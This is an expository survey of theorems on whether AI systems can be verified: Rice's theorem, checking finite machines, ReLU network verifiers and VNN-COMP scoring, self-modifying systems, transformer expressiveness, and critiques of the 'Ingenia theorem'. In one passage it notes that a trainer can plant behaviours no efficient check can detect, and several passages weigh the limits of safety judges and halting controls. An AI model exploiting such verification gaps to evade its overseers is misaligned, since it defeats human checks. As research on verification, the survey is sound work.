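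Requiring learners to be computable doesn't make every question about learnability decidable. Sterkenburg's *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) applies Rice's theorem to lists of function classes, each described by a program. If a list contains every class that a program can enumerate from some base collection, no algorithm can decide which classes on the list are learnable, unless all or none are. By the argument that Poonen describes, the learnability of infinitely many of these classes is then also independent of ZFC, provided ZFC proves only true statements of arithmetic. In 2021, Matthias Caro had already constructed a specific example, a class of computable functions that has finite VC dimension if and only if ZFC is consistent.

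## The case that real systems can be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program on a machine with unlimited memory. A developer rarely needs such a checker, because real machines have limited memory and the developer decides which programs to build. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can also be useful.

### Finite machines

A computer with 3 bits of memory has 2³ = 8 possible states. Suppose it runs a program that takes no input and makes no random choices. If it hasn't stopped after eight steps, it must have been in some state twice. Each state determines the next, so the computer will repeat the same cycle forever. Eight steps are therefore enough to find out whether it ever stops, or whether it ever outputs the word X. With M bits of memory, 2^M steps are enough. If the program takes input, a checker can repeat this for every possible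 input, treating random choices as extra input.

This doesn't contradict Turing's proof. The program D in that proof has to run the checker, so D needs at least as much memory as the checker. A checker for M-bit machines can use more than M bits, and D is then too large to be one of the machines it covers.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, object that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which only a still larger one could check, and so on. This overstates the memory required. To check a machine with M bits of memory, the checker needs M bits to simulate it and about M more to count its steps, so roughly twice the memory is enough. The obstacle is time, because the checker may have to simulate as many steps as the machine has states. A machine with a million bits of memory (125 kilobytes)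 has 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

Trying every input is also hopeless for a language model. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested 10¹⁸ prompts per second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a checker faces something like 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of 2^1,000,000. A computer that makes 10¹⁸ checks per second could check 2⁸⁰ possibilities in two weeks, but 2⁸⁰ is less than the number of five-token prompts, which is 10²⁵.

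Questions about a real computer's outputs are therefore decidable because the computer is finite, but that doesn't make them practical to answer.

### Checking infinitely many inputs at once

A checker that reads the weights doesn't have to try inputs one by one. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows that a wide range of questions about a given ReLU network are decidable even if the inputs can be any real numbers. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and it outputs 0 when it is off. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and an algorithm can decide any statement that combines linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Such statements can express, for example, that small changes to an image never change its label, that a loan decision doesn't depend on the applicant's gender, or that two networks always choose the same class.

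One of Bollig's examples is the network

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

which outputs the larger of its two inputs. The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference if x₁ is larger. A second network has the same shape but less obvious weights:

0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it also seems to approximate the larger input. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its error is always below 0.1 when both inputs are between 0 and 10. The first unit's sum is never negative in that range, which leaves three cases.

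| Case | Output | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂, so the third unit is off | 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ | 0.07 |
| x₁ > x₂, second unit on | 0.07 + 0.9943x₁ − 0.0019x₂ | 0.07 |
| x₁ > x₂, second unit off | 0.07 + 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ | 0.853 |

The answer is no. The network outputs 10.853 for the inputs 10 and 0, which neither of the two test inputs revealed. However, each extra unit can double the number of cases, and Bollig warns that useful methods must handle networks with millions of parameters.

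### Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

A verifier is *sound* if it never claims to have proved something false, and *complete* if it always settles the question. Many practical verifiers give up completeness to save time. The simplest method uses *interval bounds*, which track the lowest and highest values each part of the network could take. The small network ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1), which fitted the three data points at the start, never outputs more than 1 for inputs between 0 and 2.

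1. If x is between 0 and 2, then 1 − x is between −1 and 1, and so is x − 1.
2. After ReLU, each unit's output is between 0 and 1.
3. The network adds the two outputs, so the result is between 0 and 2.

A few additions prove that the output is at most 2 for all of these infinitely many inputs. The output is actually at most 1, but the method can't prove this because step 3 doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 0, and the second only at x = 2. A verifier that relies on these bounds has to return "don't know" for the bound of 1.

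Splitting the range solves the problem here. For inputs between 0 and 1, the second unit is always off and the first is at most 1. For inputs between 1 and 2, the first is always off and the second is at most 1. Alternatively, the verifier can use bounds that depend on x. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The first unit is therefore at most (2 − x)/2 and the second at most x/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting the range.

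α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, combines linear bounds like these with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the rules. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or running out of time earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs 150 points. A verifier that guessed would lose points on average unless it was right about 94% of the time. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so if two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that causes it.

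Even a sound verifier's proof may not apply to the program that runs. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. The organisers test counterexamples by running the network in one fixed software setup, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may give different results in another.

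Soundness alone is also of little use, since a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound. A good verifier must settle most of the cases developers care about, but it can only improve so far. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant some behaviours that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights.

### Building in the property

A developer can construct a program so that it must have a given property, instead of checking for the property afterwards. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of models that provably have the property and applying operations that provably preserve it. Every model built this way has the property, and infinitely many can be built.

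Suppose the property is that the output stays between 0 and 1 whenever the input does. The function f(x) = x has this property. If f and g have it, so do 1 − f, the product f·g and the average (f + g)/2. A designer can therefore start with x, apply these operations a million times, and know that the result has the property without checking it.

But the method leaves out some functions that have the property. For example, 4x(1 − x) also stays between 0 and 1, but no combination of these operations produces it. It equals 1 at x = ½, whereas the operations always keep numbers strictly between 0 and 1 in that range. The designer could add a new operation, but would first have to prove that it preserves the property.

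This approach partly answers the objection that nobody chose a trained network's weights for a reason. In one of Melo and colleagues' examples, the designer chooses a sigmoid for the final unit, which guarantees that the output stays between 0 and 1 whatever the trained weights are. Operations that preserve harmlessness are much harder to think of, and Melo and colleagues don't offer any. They say they intend to apply the idea to language models.

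Melo and colleagues also describe a more general method, in which a *judge function* checks each output before the system releases it. If the output fails the check, the system returns a standard answer that is known to pass. This works for any model that always finishes, but it slows the system and sometimes replaces a useful answer. They regard writing the judge as the main difficulty.

### Forcing a program to stop

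The judge can examine an output only if the system finishes producing it. An ordinary network always finishes, but a language model that writes until it produces an end-of-text token might never stop, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An AI agent that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or a built-in mechanism that eventually moves it into a final state it can't leave.

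If the system always stops and its input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can run it on all 2^L possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. Melo and colleagues call this "decidable, though intractable". They add that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned.

This is true if the designer fixes the maximum number of steps in advance, but a guarantee that the program eventually halts isn't enough. Suppose a program takes a number t, runs another program M for t steps, and outputs X only if M has halted by then. The program halts on every input, but it outputs X on some input if and only if M eventually halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether the program ever outputs X.

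Another of their suggestions is to subtract a penalty from the system's reward that grows with time. If no reward exceeds 100 and the penalty after t steps is e^(t/10), the total is negative from step 47 onwards. This is weaker than a counter, which stops the system regardless of what training produced. The penalty works only if the system maximises the intended total, which is part of what the developer needs to verify.

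### A theorem about all finite machines

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that being finite doesn't make a system verifiable, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem concerns *finite structures*, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as a group of people and who knows whom. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (a standard logical language), whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. The proof uses the halting problem.

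1. Take any Turing machine T. Write a sentence that describes a complete record of its run. It specifies the starting position, requires every later position to follow from the previous one by T's rules, and states that T halts at some point.
2. If T halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If T runs forever, there is no such finite record, so the sentence is false in every finite structure.
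3. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when T never halts. An algorithm that could decide this would solve the halting problem.

The paper treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. This doesn't rule out checking one fixed machine, as the paper accepts in a corollary. It also doesn't rule out checking all machines up to a given size, because there are only finitely many of them. In principle, a developer could check every machine with no more memory than currently exists on Earth. The theorem applies only when size is unlimited, just as halting is undecidable only when the number of steps is unlimited.

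The paper replies that a system that modifies itself may end up in a different configuration, so the guarantee has to cover every configuration it might reach. If the system rewrites its code within the same memory, however, the code is part of the machine's state, so a search through all states already includes every rewritten version. A system that can acquire more memory is harder to check because the old certificate may no longer apply. Its developer would have to limit its growth or repeat the check before each expansion.

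A separate theorem in the paper applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Under certain conditions, including that the modification makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification leaves its safety status unchanged. A system can still have a lasting certificate while it keeps changing what it computes, although the paper concludes that it must stop changing first. Suppose a system starts with f(x) = x and repeatedly replaces f with the average of f and f². At x = 0.5 its output is 0.5, then 0.375, then about 0.258. The function never stops changing, but its output stays between 0 and 1 for inputs in that range, because the modification preserves this property. The paper does say that restricting a system to suitable modifications avoids the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement.

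The paper also proves that any verifier that checks only finitely many outputs, and approves a system when all of them are correct, will approve some unsafe systems. A system can behave well on the checked inputs and badly on all others. This limits testing, but the paper claims that every verifier that finishes in finite time has the same limitation. Interval bounds are a counterexample, since they cover every input between 0 and 2 with a few additions.

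Its claim about speed is more relevant to real systems. The paper argues that if P ≠ PSPACE, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every specification in a sufficiently expressive language, even in a fixed finite environment. It compares this to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. An algorithm could determine the best move in each one, but no computer could finish the calculation.

### Choosing what to give up

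Each way of checking a real system has a different disadvantage.

| Method | What it applies to | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | Any program with fixed limits on memory and input | Exponential | Nothing |
| Going through the on/off cases | ReLU networks and properties that linear statements can express | Can double with each unit | Nothing |
| Interval or linear bounds | Networks whose activation functions the verifier can bound | Low without splitting | True properties that the bounds are too loose to prove |
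| Property-preserving operations | Only programs built from those operations | Proofs for each operation, then almost nothing | Other programs with the same property |
| Step limit and judge | Any program that the developer can cut off | One run of the judge per output | Useful answers that the system had no time to finish |

Another option is *proof-carrying code*, where a system must supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it. The checker only has to verify the proof, so it can be much simpler than the system. But as the paper on unverifiability points out, the system can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

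These methods are strong evidence that real systems can be checked for narrow properties, such as a limit on a controller's output or stability under small changes to an image. The evidence is much weaker for a large language model and a property like "does no harm", because trying every prompt is impossible and every method needs a precise statement of the property. Bollig makes a similar point about image classifiers, arguing that it is extremely difficult to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network to recognise dogs. Melo and colleagues assume that a suitable judge function already exists.

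## How repetition, memory and precision change the cost of verification

Checking the on/off cases of a ReLU network can take exponential time. Unless P = NP, no verifier can avoid such growth on every network, even if the network runs only once per input. Verification can become undecidable if the network runs repeatedly on its own output or reads inputs of any length.

### One pass through a ReLU network

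The basic verification question is whether any input in a given region leads to an output in another given region, such as a set of forbidden outputs. Bollig proves that this is hard with a reduction from SAT. Take the formula

(p or not-q or r) and (not-p or not-r)

and a network with inputs p, q and r that computes

[1 − ReLU(q − p − r)] + [1 − ReLU(p + r − 1)]

Let 1 mean true and 0 mean false. The first ReLU outputs 1 only if q is true and the other two are false, which is the only way to make the first clause false. The second outputs 1 only if p and r are both true, which makes the second clause false. The network's output is therefore the number of true clauses, and the formula has a solution exactly when the output can be 2.

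This works only if the inputs are whole numbers. No assignment satisfies all of (p or q), (p or not-q), (not-p or q) and (not-p or not-q), yet p = q = ½ would give the full count of 4. To rule out fractions, the network gets an extra output for each variable, such as ReLU(p − ½) + ReLU(½ − p) − ½, which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. Because the property being verified also requires every extra output to be zero, a fast verifier would give a fast way to solve SAT.

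The problem is also in NP, because a short list of which units are on is enough evidence for a yes answer. Given this list, linear programming quickly finds an input that turns on exactly those units and produces a forbidden output, or shows that there is none. Verification of a single pass is therefore NP-complete. Developers usually hope for the answer no, which means the network is safe, but if NP ≠ coNP, some safe networks have no short proof that they are safe.

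*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that the problem stays NP-complete even with at most four units per layer, as long as the number of layers can grow. With one unit per layer it can be solved in polynomial time, and with two its difficulty is unknown.

### A tape stored in a number

Bournez and colleagues mainly study what happens when a network runs repeatedly on its own output, as a neural controller does when it chooses a new action at every time step. Their networks take four numbers between 0 and 1 and return four numbers in the same range. They prove that for every Turing machine, some such network simulates it exactly.

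A Turing machine keeps its data on a tape of 0s and 1s, which the network has to store as a single number. Ordinary binary doesn't work because 0.0111... and 0.1 are equal, so two different tapes would share a number. The network also couldn't read the first bit exactly, because that bit changes abruptly at ½ and the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

Base 4 solves both problems if a tape bit of 0 becomes the digit 1 and a tape bit of 1 becomes the digit 3. The tape 10 is then

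x = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16

Two ReLUs are enough to read its first bit:

b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

Here 4x = 3.25, so b = 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. To remove this bit, the network computes 4x − 1 − 2b = 3.25 − 3 = 1/4, which encodes the remaining tape, 0. Reading that tape gives b = 0, because 4x is now 1. The method works because 4x is always between 1 and 2 if the first bit is 0 and between 3 and 4 if it is 1. The formula can therefore rise continuously from 0 to 1 between 2 and 3, where 4x never falls.

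The network adds a bit b to the front of a tape by replacing the tape's number x with (x + 1 + 2b)/4. It can simulate a Turing machine using only reading, removing and adding bits at the front if it splits the tape at the machine's head. One number encodes the part to the left of the head, with the nearest cell first, and another encodes the part from the head onwards. Suppose the left part is 0, stored as 1/4, the right part is 10, and the machine's rule is to replace the 1 with a 0 and move right. The network removes the 1 from the right part, leaving 1/4, and adds a 0 to the front of the left part, giving (1/4 + 1)/4 = 5/16, which encodes 00.

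The machine's rule also depends on its current state, which the network stores in a few extra digits at the front of the right part. The third number is working space. Siegelmann and Sontag introduced this way of storing a tape in 1991. They used it to show that recurrent networks, which update a set of numbers at every step, can simulate all Turing machines. The number of layers in Bournez and colleagues' network grows only polynomially with the size of the machine, and the number of repetitions is proportional to the machine's running time. A universal machine runs any program on its tape, so a single fixed network that simulates one can carry out any computation.

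### Starting points that encode no tape

The simulation is exact for numbers that encode a tape, but verifiers check whole regions, usually boxes such as "every pixel within 0.01 of its original value", and almost no point in a box encodes a tape. At x = 5/8, for example, 4x = 2.5 and the formula gives ½ as the bit. After that, the values no longer correspond to any state of the machine, and the network might enter the forbidden region even if the machine it simulates never would. A verifier would then correctly report a violation, but the reduction would fail because that violation would reveal nothing about the machine.

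An extra layer that computes a continuous function can't first turn every point of a convex region (one without holes or dents, such as a box) into a valid tape, unless it gives the same tape everywhere. Valid encodings have gaps between them, however close together they are, and the output of a continuous function can't jump across a gap as the input moves smoothly from one point to another.

Bournez and colleagues instead make the network detect invalid tapes as it reads them, using the fourth number, which they call a validity certificate. Before each simulated step, the network computes an error that is zero if 4x is between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, and positive otherwise. For x = 5/8, the error is 0.5. The fourth number starts at zero, and each step sets it to the larger of its old value and the error, so it never falls. The forbidden region contains only points where the fourth number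 is zero, so a run that has read an invalid digit can never count as a violation. Invalid digits that the machine never reaches don't affect the result, since the run is the same as on a valid tape.

An earlier network for simulating Turing machines needed only three numbers, but its behaviour on invalid tapes was unspecified. With the certificate, the hardness results cover boxes, which are the kind of region verifiers handle in practice.

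### Limits on the number of steps

Verifying a repeated network means checking whether any starting point in one region leads into another region within T repetitions. The difficulty depends on how T is written. A limit of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary.

| Limit on repetitions | Difficulty with four numbers | Question about Turing machines |
|---|---|---|
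| In unary | NP-complete | Does the machine accept some input within T steps? |
| In binary | NEXP-complete | The same, but T can be exponentially larger than its written form |
| None | RE-complete, so undecidable | Does the machine ever halt? |

When the limit on repetitions is written in unary, a verifier can check a proposed starting point by running the network, because the number of repetitions is no larger than the length of the problem statement. A 100-digit binary limit allows around 10³⁰ repetitions, so checking even one starting point may be impractical. With no limit, verification is undecidable even for a single starting point.

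Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make verification tractable in general. Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the network's lowest possible output with an error below ¼ is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable for the same three kinds of limit. They also extend NP-completeness to smooth activations such as the sigmoid, with six units per layer and a small tolerance around the forbidden region. That result covers a single pass or a unary limit, but the binary case remains open.

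The undecidability depends on exact arithmetic. Each removal of a bit multiplies the stored number, and any rounding error in it, by 4. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 bits of tape. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with at most 2^(kD) states. Verification is therefore decidable, but four 64-bit numbers allow up to 2²⁵⁶ states, or about 10⁷⁷, which makes this approach impractical.

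The hard networks also stretch the distance between nearby points by a factor of 4. Engineers sometimes train networks that never increase the distance between two points, and these can't unpack a tape in this way. Bournez and colleagues believe that such networks are easier to verify but haven't proved it. They say their worst-case results don't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

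### Inputs without a length limit

A network that reads its input one symbol at a time can be just as hard to check, because the input can be arbitrarily long. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary recurrent ReLU network accepts at least one input. The proof uses *Post's correspondence problem*, an undecidable puzzle about pairs of bit strings. The aim is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the joined first strings equal the joined second strings. For the pairs (1, 11) and (110, 10), taking each pair once in that order gives 1110 both times.

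The network reads a sequence of pairs and keeps one number for each of the two joined strings. Adding a bit u to the end of a string changes its number from p to (p + u)/2. Starting from 0, the string 1110 gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and finally 0.4375. Every string in the proof begins with 1, which ensures that different strings give different numbers. If the network accepts when its two numbers are equal, it accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The proof again needs exact numbers, because the network has to store everything it has read.

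### What chain of thought adds

Current language models are *transformers*, which pass all the tokens of a text through a fixed number of layers. A mechanism called *attention* lets each position collect information from other positions. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. In a chain of thought, the model writes a token, adds it to the text and runs again, so each pass can continue from the results of earlier ones.

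Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than transformers without one. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, summarize earlier work as finding that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve, while transformers that can first write polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P. These results concern what some choice of weights can compute, not whether training will find those weights. They also allow the model's precision or size to grow slowly with input length.

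Li and Wang prove that a transformer of constant size is enough if its *context window*, the number of recent tokens it can use when it writes the next one, can grow. Constant-size transformers with a window of length s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s.

The transformer can't do more because a Turing machine can keep the last s tokens on its tape, compute the next token, erase the oldest one and reuse its working space. To show that the transformer can simulate such a machine, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue. At each step, the model reads the oldest token and writes a new one at the end. Suppose the window contains 101 and the simulated machine has to flip every bit. The model reads 1 and writes 0, which leaves 010. It then reads 0 and writes 1, then reads 1 and writes 0, which leaves the flipped string 010. Each token also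 records the state of the simulated machine.

Moving left on the tape is slower, because the model has to copy almost the entire queue. A computation with t steps and s cells of memory may therefore need a number of tokens proportional to t·s. If it takes a million steps and uses 1,000 cells, the chain of thought may need around a billion tokens, but a window of a few thousand could be enough. Earlier proofs needed a window that grew with the running time. A smaller window matters for problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, which needs little memory but probably an enormous number of steps in the worst case.

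### Fixed transformers and agents

Li and Wang's transformer isn't completely fixed, because a formula changes how it encodes token positions as the window grows. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single, completely fixed transformer with fixed precision can't even do arithmetic on inputs of every length. The sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but on very long inputs the rounded position codes begin to repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the model must get some of these sums wrong. This doesn't contradict Li and Wang, who adjust the position codes and use a simplified form of attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions.

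Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve this problem. With L layers, changing one of n tokens (other than the last) changes the model's output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. For three layers and a million tokens, that is about 0.0002 times the constant. A single digit can change the answer to a sum, so once the input is long enough, the model can't always score the right answer above the others by a fixed margin. The constant depends on the weights and may be large, so the bound doesn't show at what length a particular model will begin to fail.

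An agent can avoid these limits by storing its work outside the transformer. Qiao and colleagues describe an agent that uses fixed-precision transformers to decide and carry out each step, along with a separate memory and simple tools. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind computes the same function. If the memory is unlimited, the halting problem therefore applies to these agents as a class.

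### Whether a transformer accepts any input

The simplest verification question about a transformer is whether it accepts any input, where accepting might mean classifying a text as harmful. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this question for encoders, which read a text and classify it in one pass. The question is undecidable for a class of encoders with unlimited precision, even without a chain of thought, because the text can have any length. It remains undecidable if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which means that going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles that number.

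| Model | Precision | Length of input | Does it accept any input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain encoders | Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Certain encoders | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Encoders with repeating position codes | Fixed | Unlimited | Decidable, but potentially very costly |
| Transformers whose attention selects one position | Fixed | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

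The last row comes from Bergsträßer and colleagues. In their model, *unique hard attention*, each position takes information from only the position with the highest score. EXPSPACE contains NEXP, so the question is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete.

A small transformer can be hard to verify because it can check very long computations. Bergsträßer and colleagues use inputs that list the contents of a long tape, with an address before each cell. With four-bit addresses, the input begins with 0000 and the content of the first cell, then 0001 and the content of the second, and so on up to 1111. Attention can compare cells by their addresses, so the transformer can check whether an input is a correct record of a Turing machine's run. N address bits can label 2^N cells, and a machine with that much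 tape can run for about 2^(2^N) steps before it halts. With N = 10, there are 1,024 cells, and a machine that uses them as a binary counter takes more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. A transformer of modest size may therefore reject every input short enough to test and still accept a much longer one.

Commercial language models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over many positions, so the EXPSPACE result doesn't apply to them directly. The result still shows that fixed precision alone doesn't make verification practical.

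### The limits of deployed models

Deployed models have fixed precision and a limited context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a 256,000-token window. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each takes about 17 bits to store, so a full window holds roughly half a megabyte. If the model always chooses the most likely next token, its output depends only on the window's contents. The model is then a finite machine, so it is decidable whether it will ever write a given word, but the window can have 10^1,280,000 different contents.

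The undecidability results therefore don't apply to a model on its own, and the results on limited computation are more relevant. They suggest that verification will take more computation as developers allow longer inputs and chains of thought. The limits are less clear for agents. An agent that can write files or run programs has far more memory than its context window provides, and a verifier would have to account for all of it.

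### Tools for checking transformers

Verifiers such as those in the annual competition mostly handle networks with a fixed number of inputs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that covers inputs of every length, but it checks programs in a small language called C-RASP instead of trained networks. C-RASP programs mainly count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a program that recognises balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets. It accepts if the totals are equal at the end and the closing count never exceeded the opening count. Theory and experiments suggest that C-RASP describes fairly well what transformers can learn from short texts and then apply to longer ones.

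The tool translates a C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and passes it to an existing checker, Kind2. Kind2 tries to prove the property for all inputs or find a counterexample. Some checks may never finish, because even for C-RASP it is undecidable whether a program accepts at least one input.

Jiang and colleagues tested two uses of the tool on 18 benchmark languages, with a time limit of 300 seconds. In the first use, the goal was to find a small program equivalent to a given one. A search proposed programs, and Kind2 either proved that the two were equivalent or returned an input on which they differed, which guided the search. This succeeded for 15 languages, with total checking times between 10.0 and 90.8 seconds. Balanced brackets took 21 rounds, with 27.7 seconds of searching and 41.7 seconds of checking. In the second use, the program had to fit labelled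 examples and accept only inputs that a given specification allowed. This succeeded for 11 languages, with checking times between 6.3 and 48.2 seconds. The failures don't necessarily mean that checking was too slow, because the search may not have found a suitable program in time.

These are good results for an undecidable problem, but the benchmarks are simple patterns such as "more a's than b's". There is also no practical way to turn a trained transformer into a C-RASP program, since existing translations work only for certain idealised transformers. A proof about a C-RASP program therefore doesn't carry over to a language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead translates the kind of transformer used in language models into weighted automata, which are finite-state machines with numbers on their transitions. Verifiers could then use existing algorithms from automata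 theory. However, the method faces severe computational obstacles with realistic vocabularies, and the paper doesn't test it on a real transformer.

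## Whether the theorems limit human-level AI

Some researchers have used theorems like these to argue that nobody will build an AI with human abilities, or that such an AI could not be both reliable and trusted. The best-known argument of the first kind comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they claim that finding one from examples of human behaviour is intractable. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions.

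### Learning human behaviour from examples

Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in that situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that count as human-like in situation s. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

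P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like, it is 25%. The margin ε(n) must be *non-negligible*, which means that for large n it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. With yes-or-no behaviours, n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², a program that is right 50.01% of the time would be good enough. The learner doesn't even have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is also non-negligible.

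The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which every n-bit input comes with a one-bit label. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

- Some efficient program of size at most k gets every label right.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to decide which case holds. With c = ½ and n = 10,000, the advantage over guessing in the second case is at most about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart from samples is NP-hard, even though they differ so much. A fast learner for AI-by-Learning could tell them apart as follows.

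1. Give the learner samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

In the first case a good program exists, so the learner will sometimes find one that beats guessing, while in the second case no program within the size limit can do so. Suppose the learner succeeds in 1% of its runs, and its successful programs are right 51% of the time. The probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 0.00004, and 200,000 test samples per program are enough to distinguish 51% from 50% reliably. The procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast learner would give a fast randomised algorithm for every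 problem in NP.

This proof depends on the size limit. The second case doesn't cover programs much larger than k, so a learner that could output one might beat guessing in that case too, and step 4 would then give the wrong answer. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, which replaces K with a larger limit. But an engineer with spare memory doesn't need to know whether a program of one particular size exists, just as an engineer with a wide network doesn't need to know whether two hidden units would be enough. Pseudorandom functions would remove the dependence on the size limit, because no efficient learner can predict them however large its program, but the proof would then need a cryptographic assumption.

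### Why better data or engineering would not help

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder problem than the hypothetical Dr. Ingenia. Her data contain no errors or sampling bias, whereas real training data mostly come from the internet, without the context in which people produced them. She may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and she only has to do slightly better than guessing. They reason that if the task is intractable even for her, better data or methods can't make it tractable for anyone else.

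They accept that learning may be practical for very simple situations, but they expect the time and data required to become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They conclude that any system a developer finishes in a reasonable time has failed to solve the problem. They call such systems "decoys" and say that, however impressive these systems look, they will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But a system can make that many errors and still be highly accurate. There are about 10³⁰ situations of 100 bits, so even a system that is right in 99% of them is wrong in about 10²⁸.

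Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building the system in parts wouldn't help either. If engineers could quickly build separate models of language, perception and planning, and quickly combine them, they would have a fast solution to AI-by-Learning, which the theorem rules out. The argument is valid, but it gives no independent reason to think the task is hard, since it relies on the theorem applying to human behaviour.

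Much of their paper is about psychology. They want researchers to stop treating trained systems as explanations of the mind and to use computer science to test whether theories of the mind are possible. Part of this argument doesn't need the theorem. Two programs can sort a list in different ways and produce the same result, so a system that imitated people perfectly could still work differently inside.

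### An arbitrary distribution

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof concerns a different problem from the one van Rooij and colleagues describe. They describe D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the reduction allows D to be any distribution that an efficient process can generate. A learner that works well on human behaviour may fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 1 of the reduction fails.

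One could define AI-by-Learning to require success on every such distribution, and Guerzhoy points out that the original paper's appendix does this. The proof then works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable function from examples. Researchers have known versions of this since Valiant's work in 1984. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

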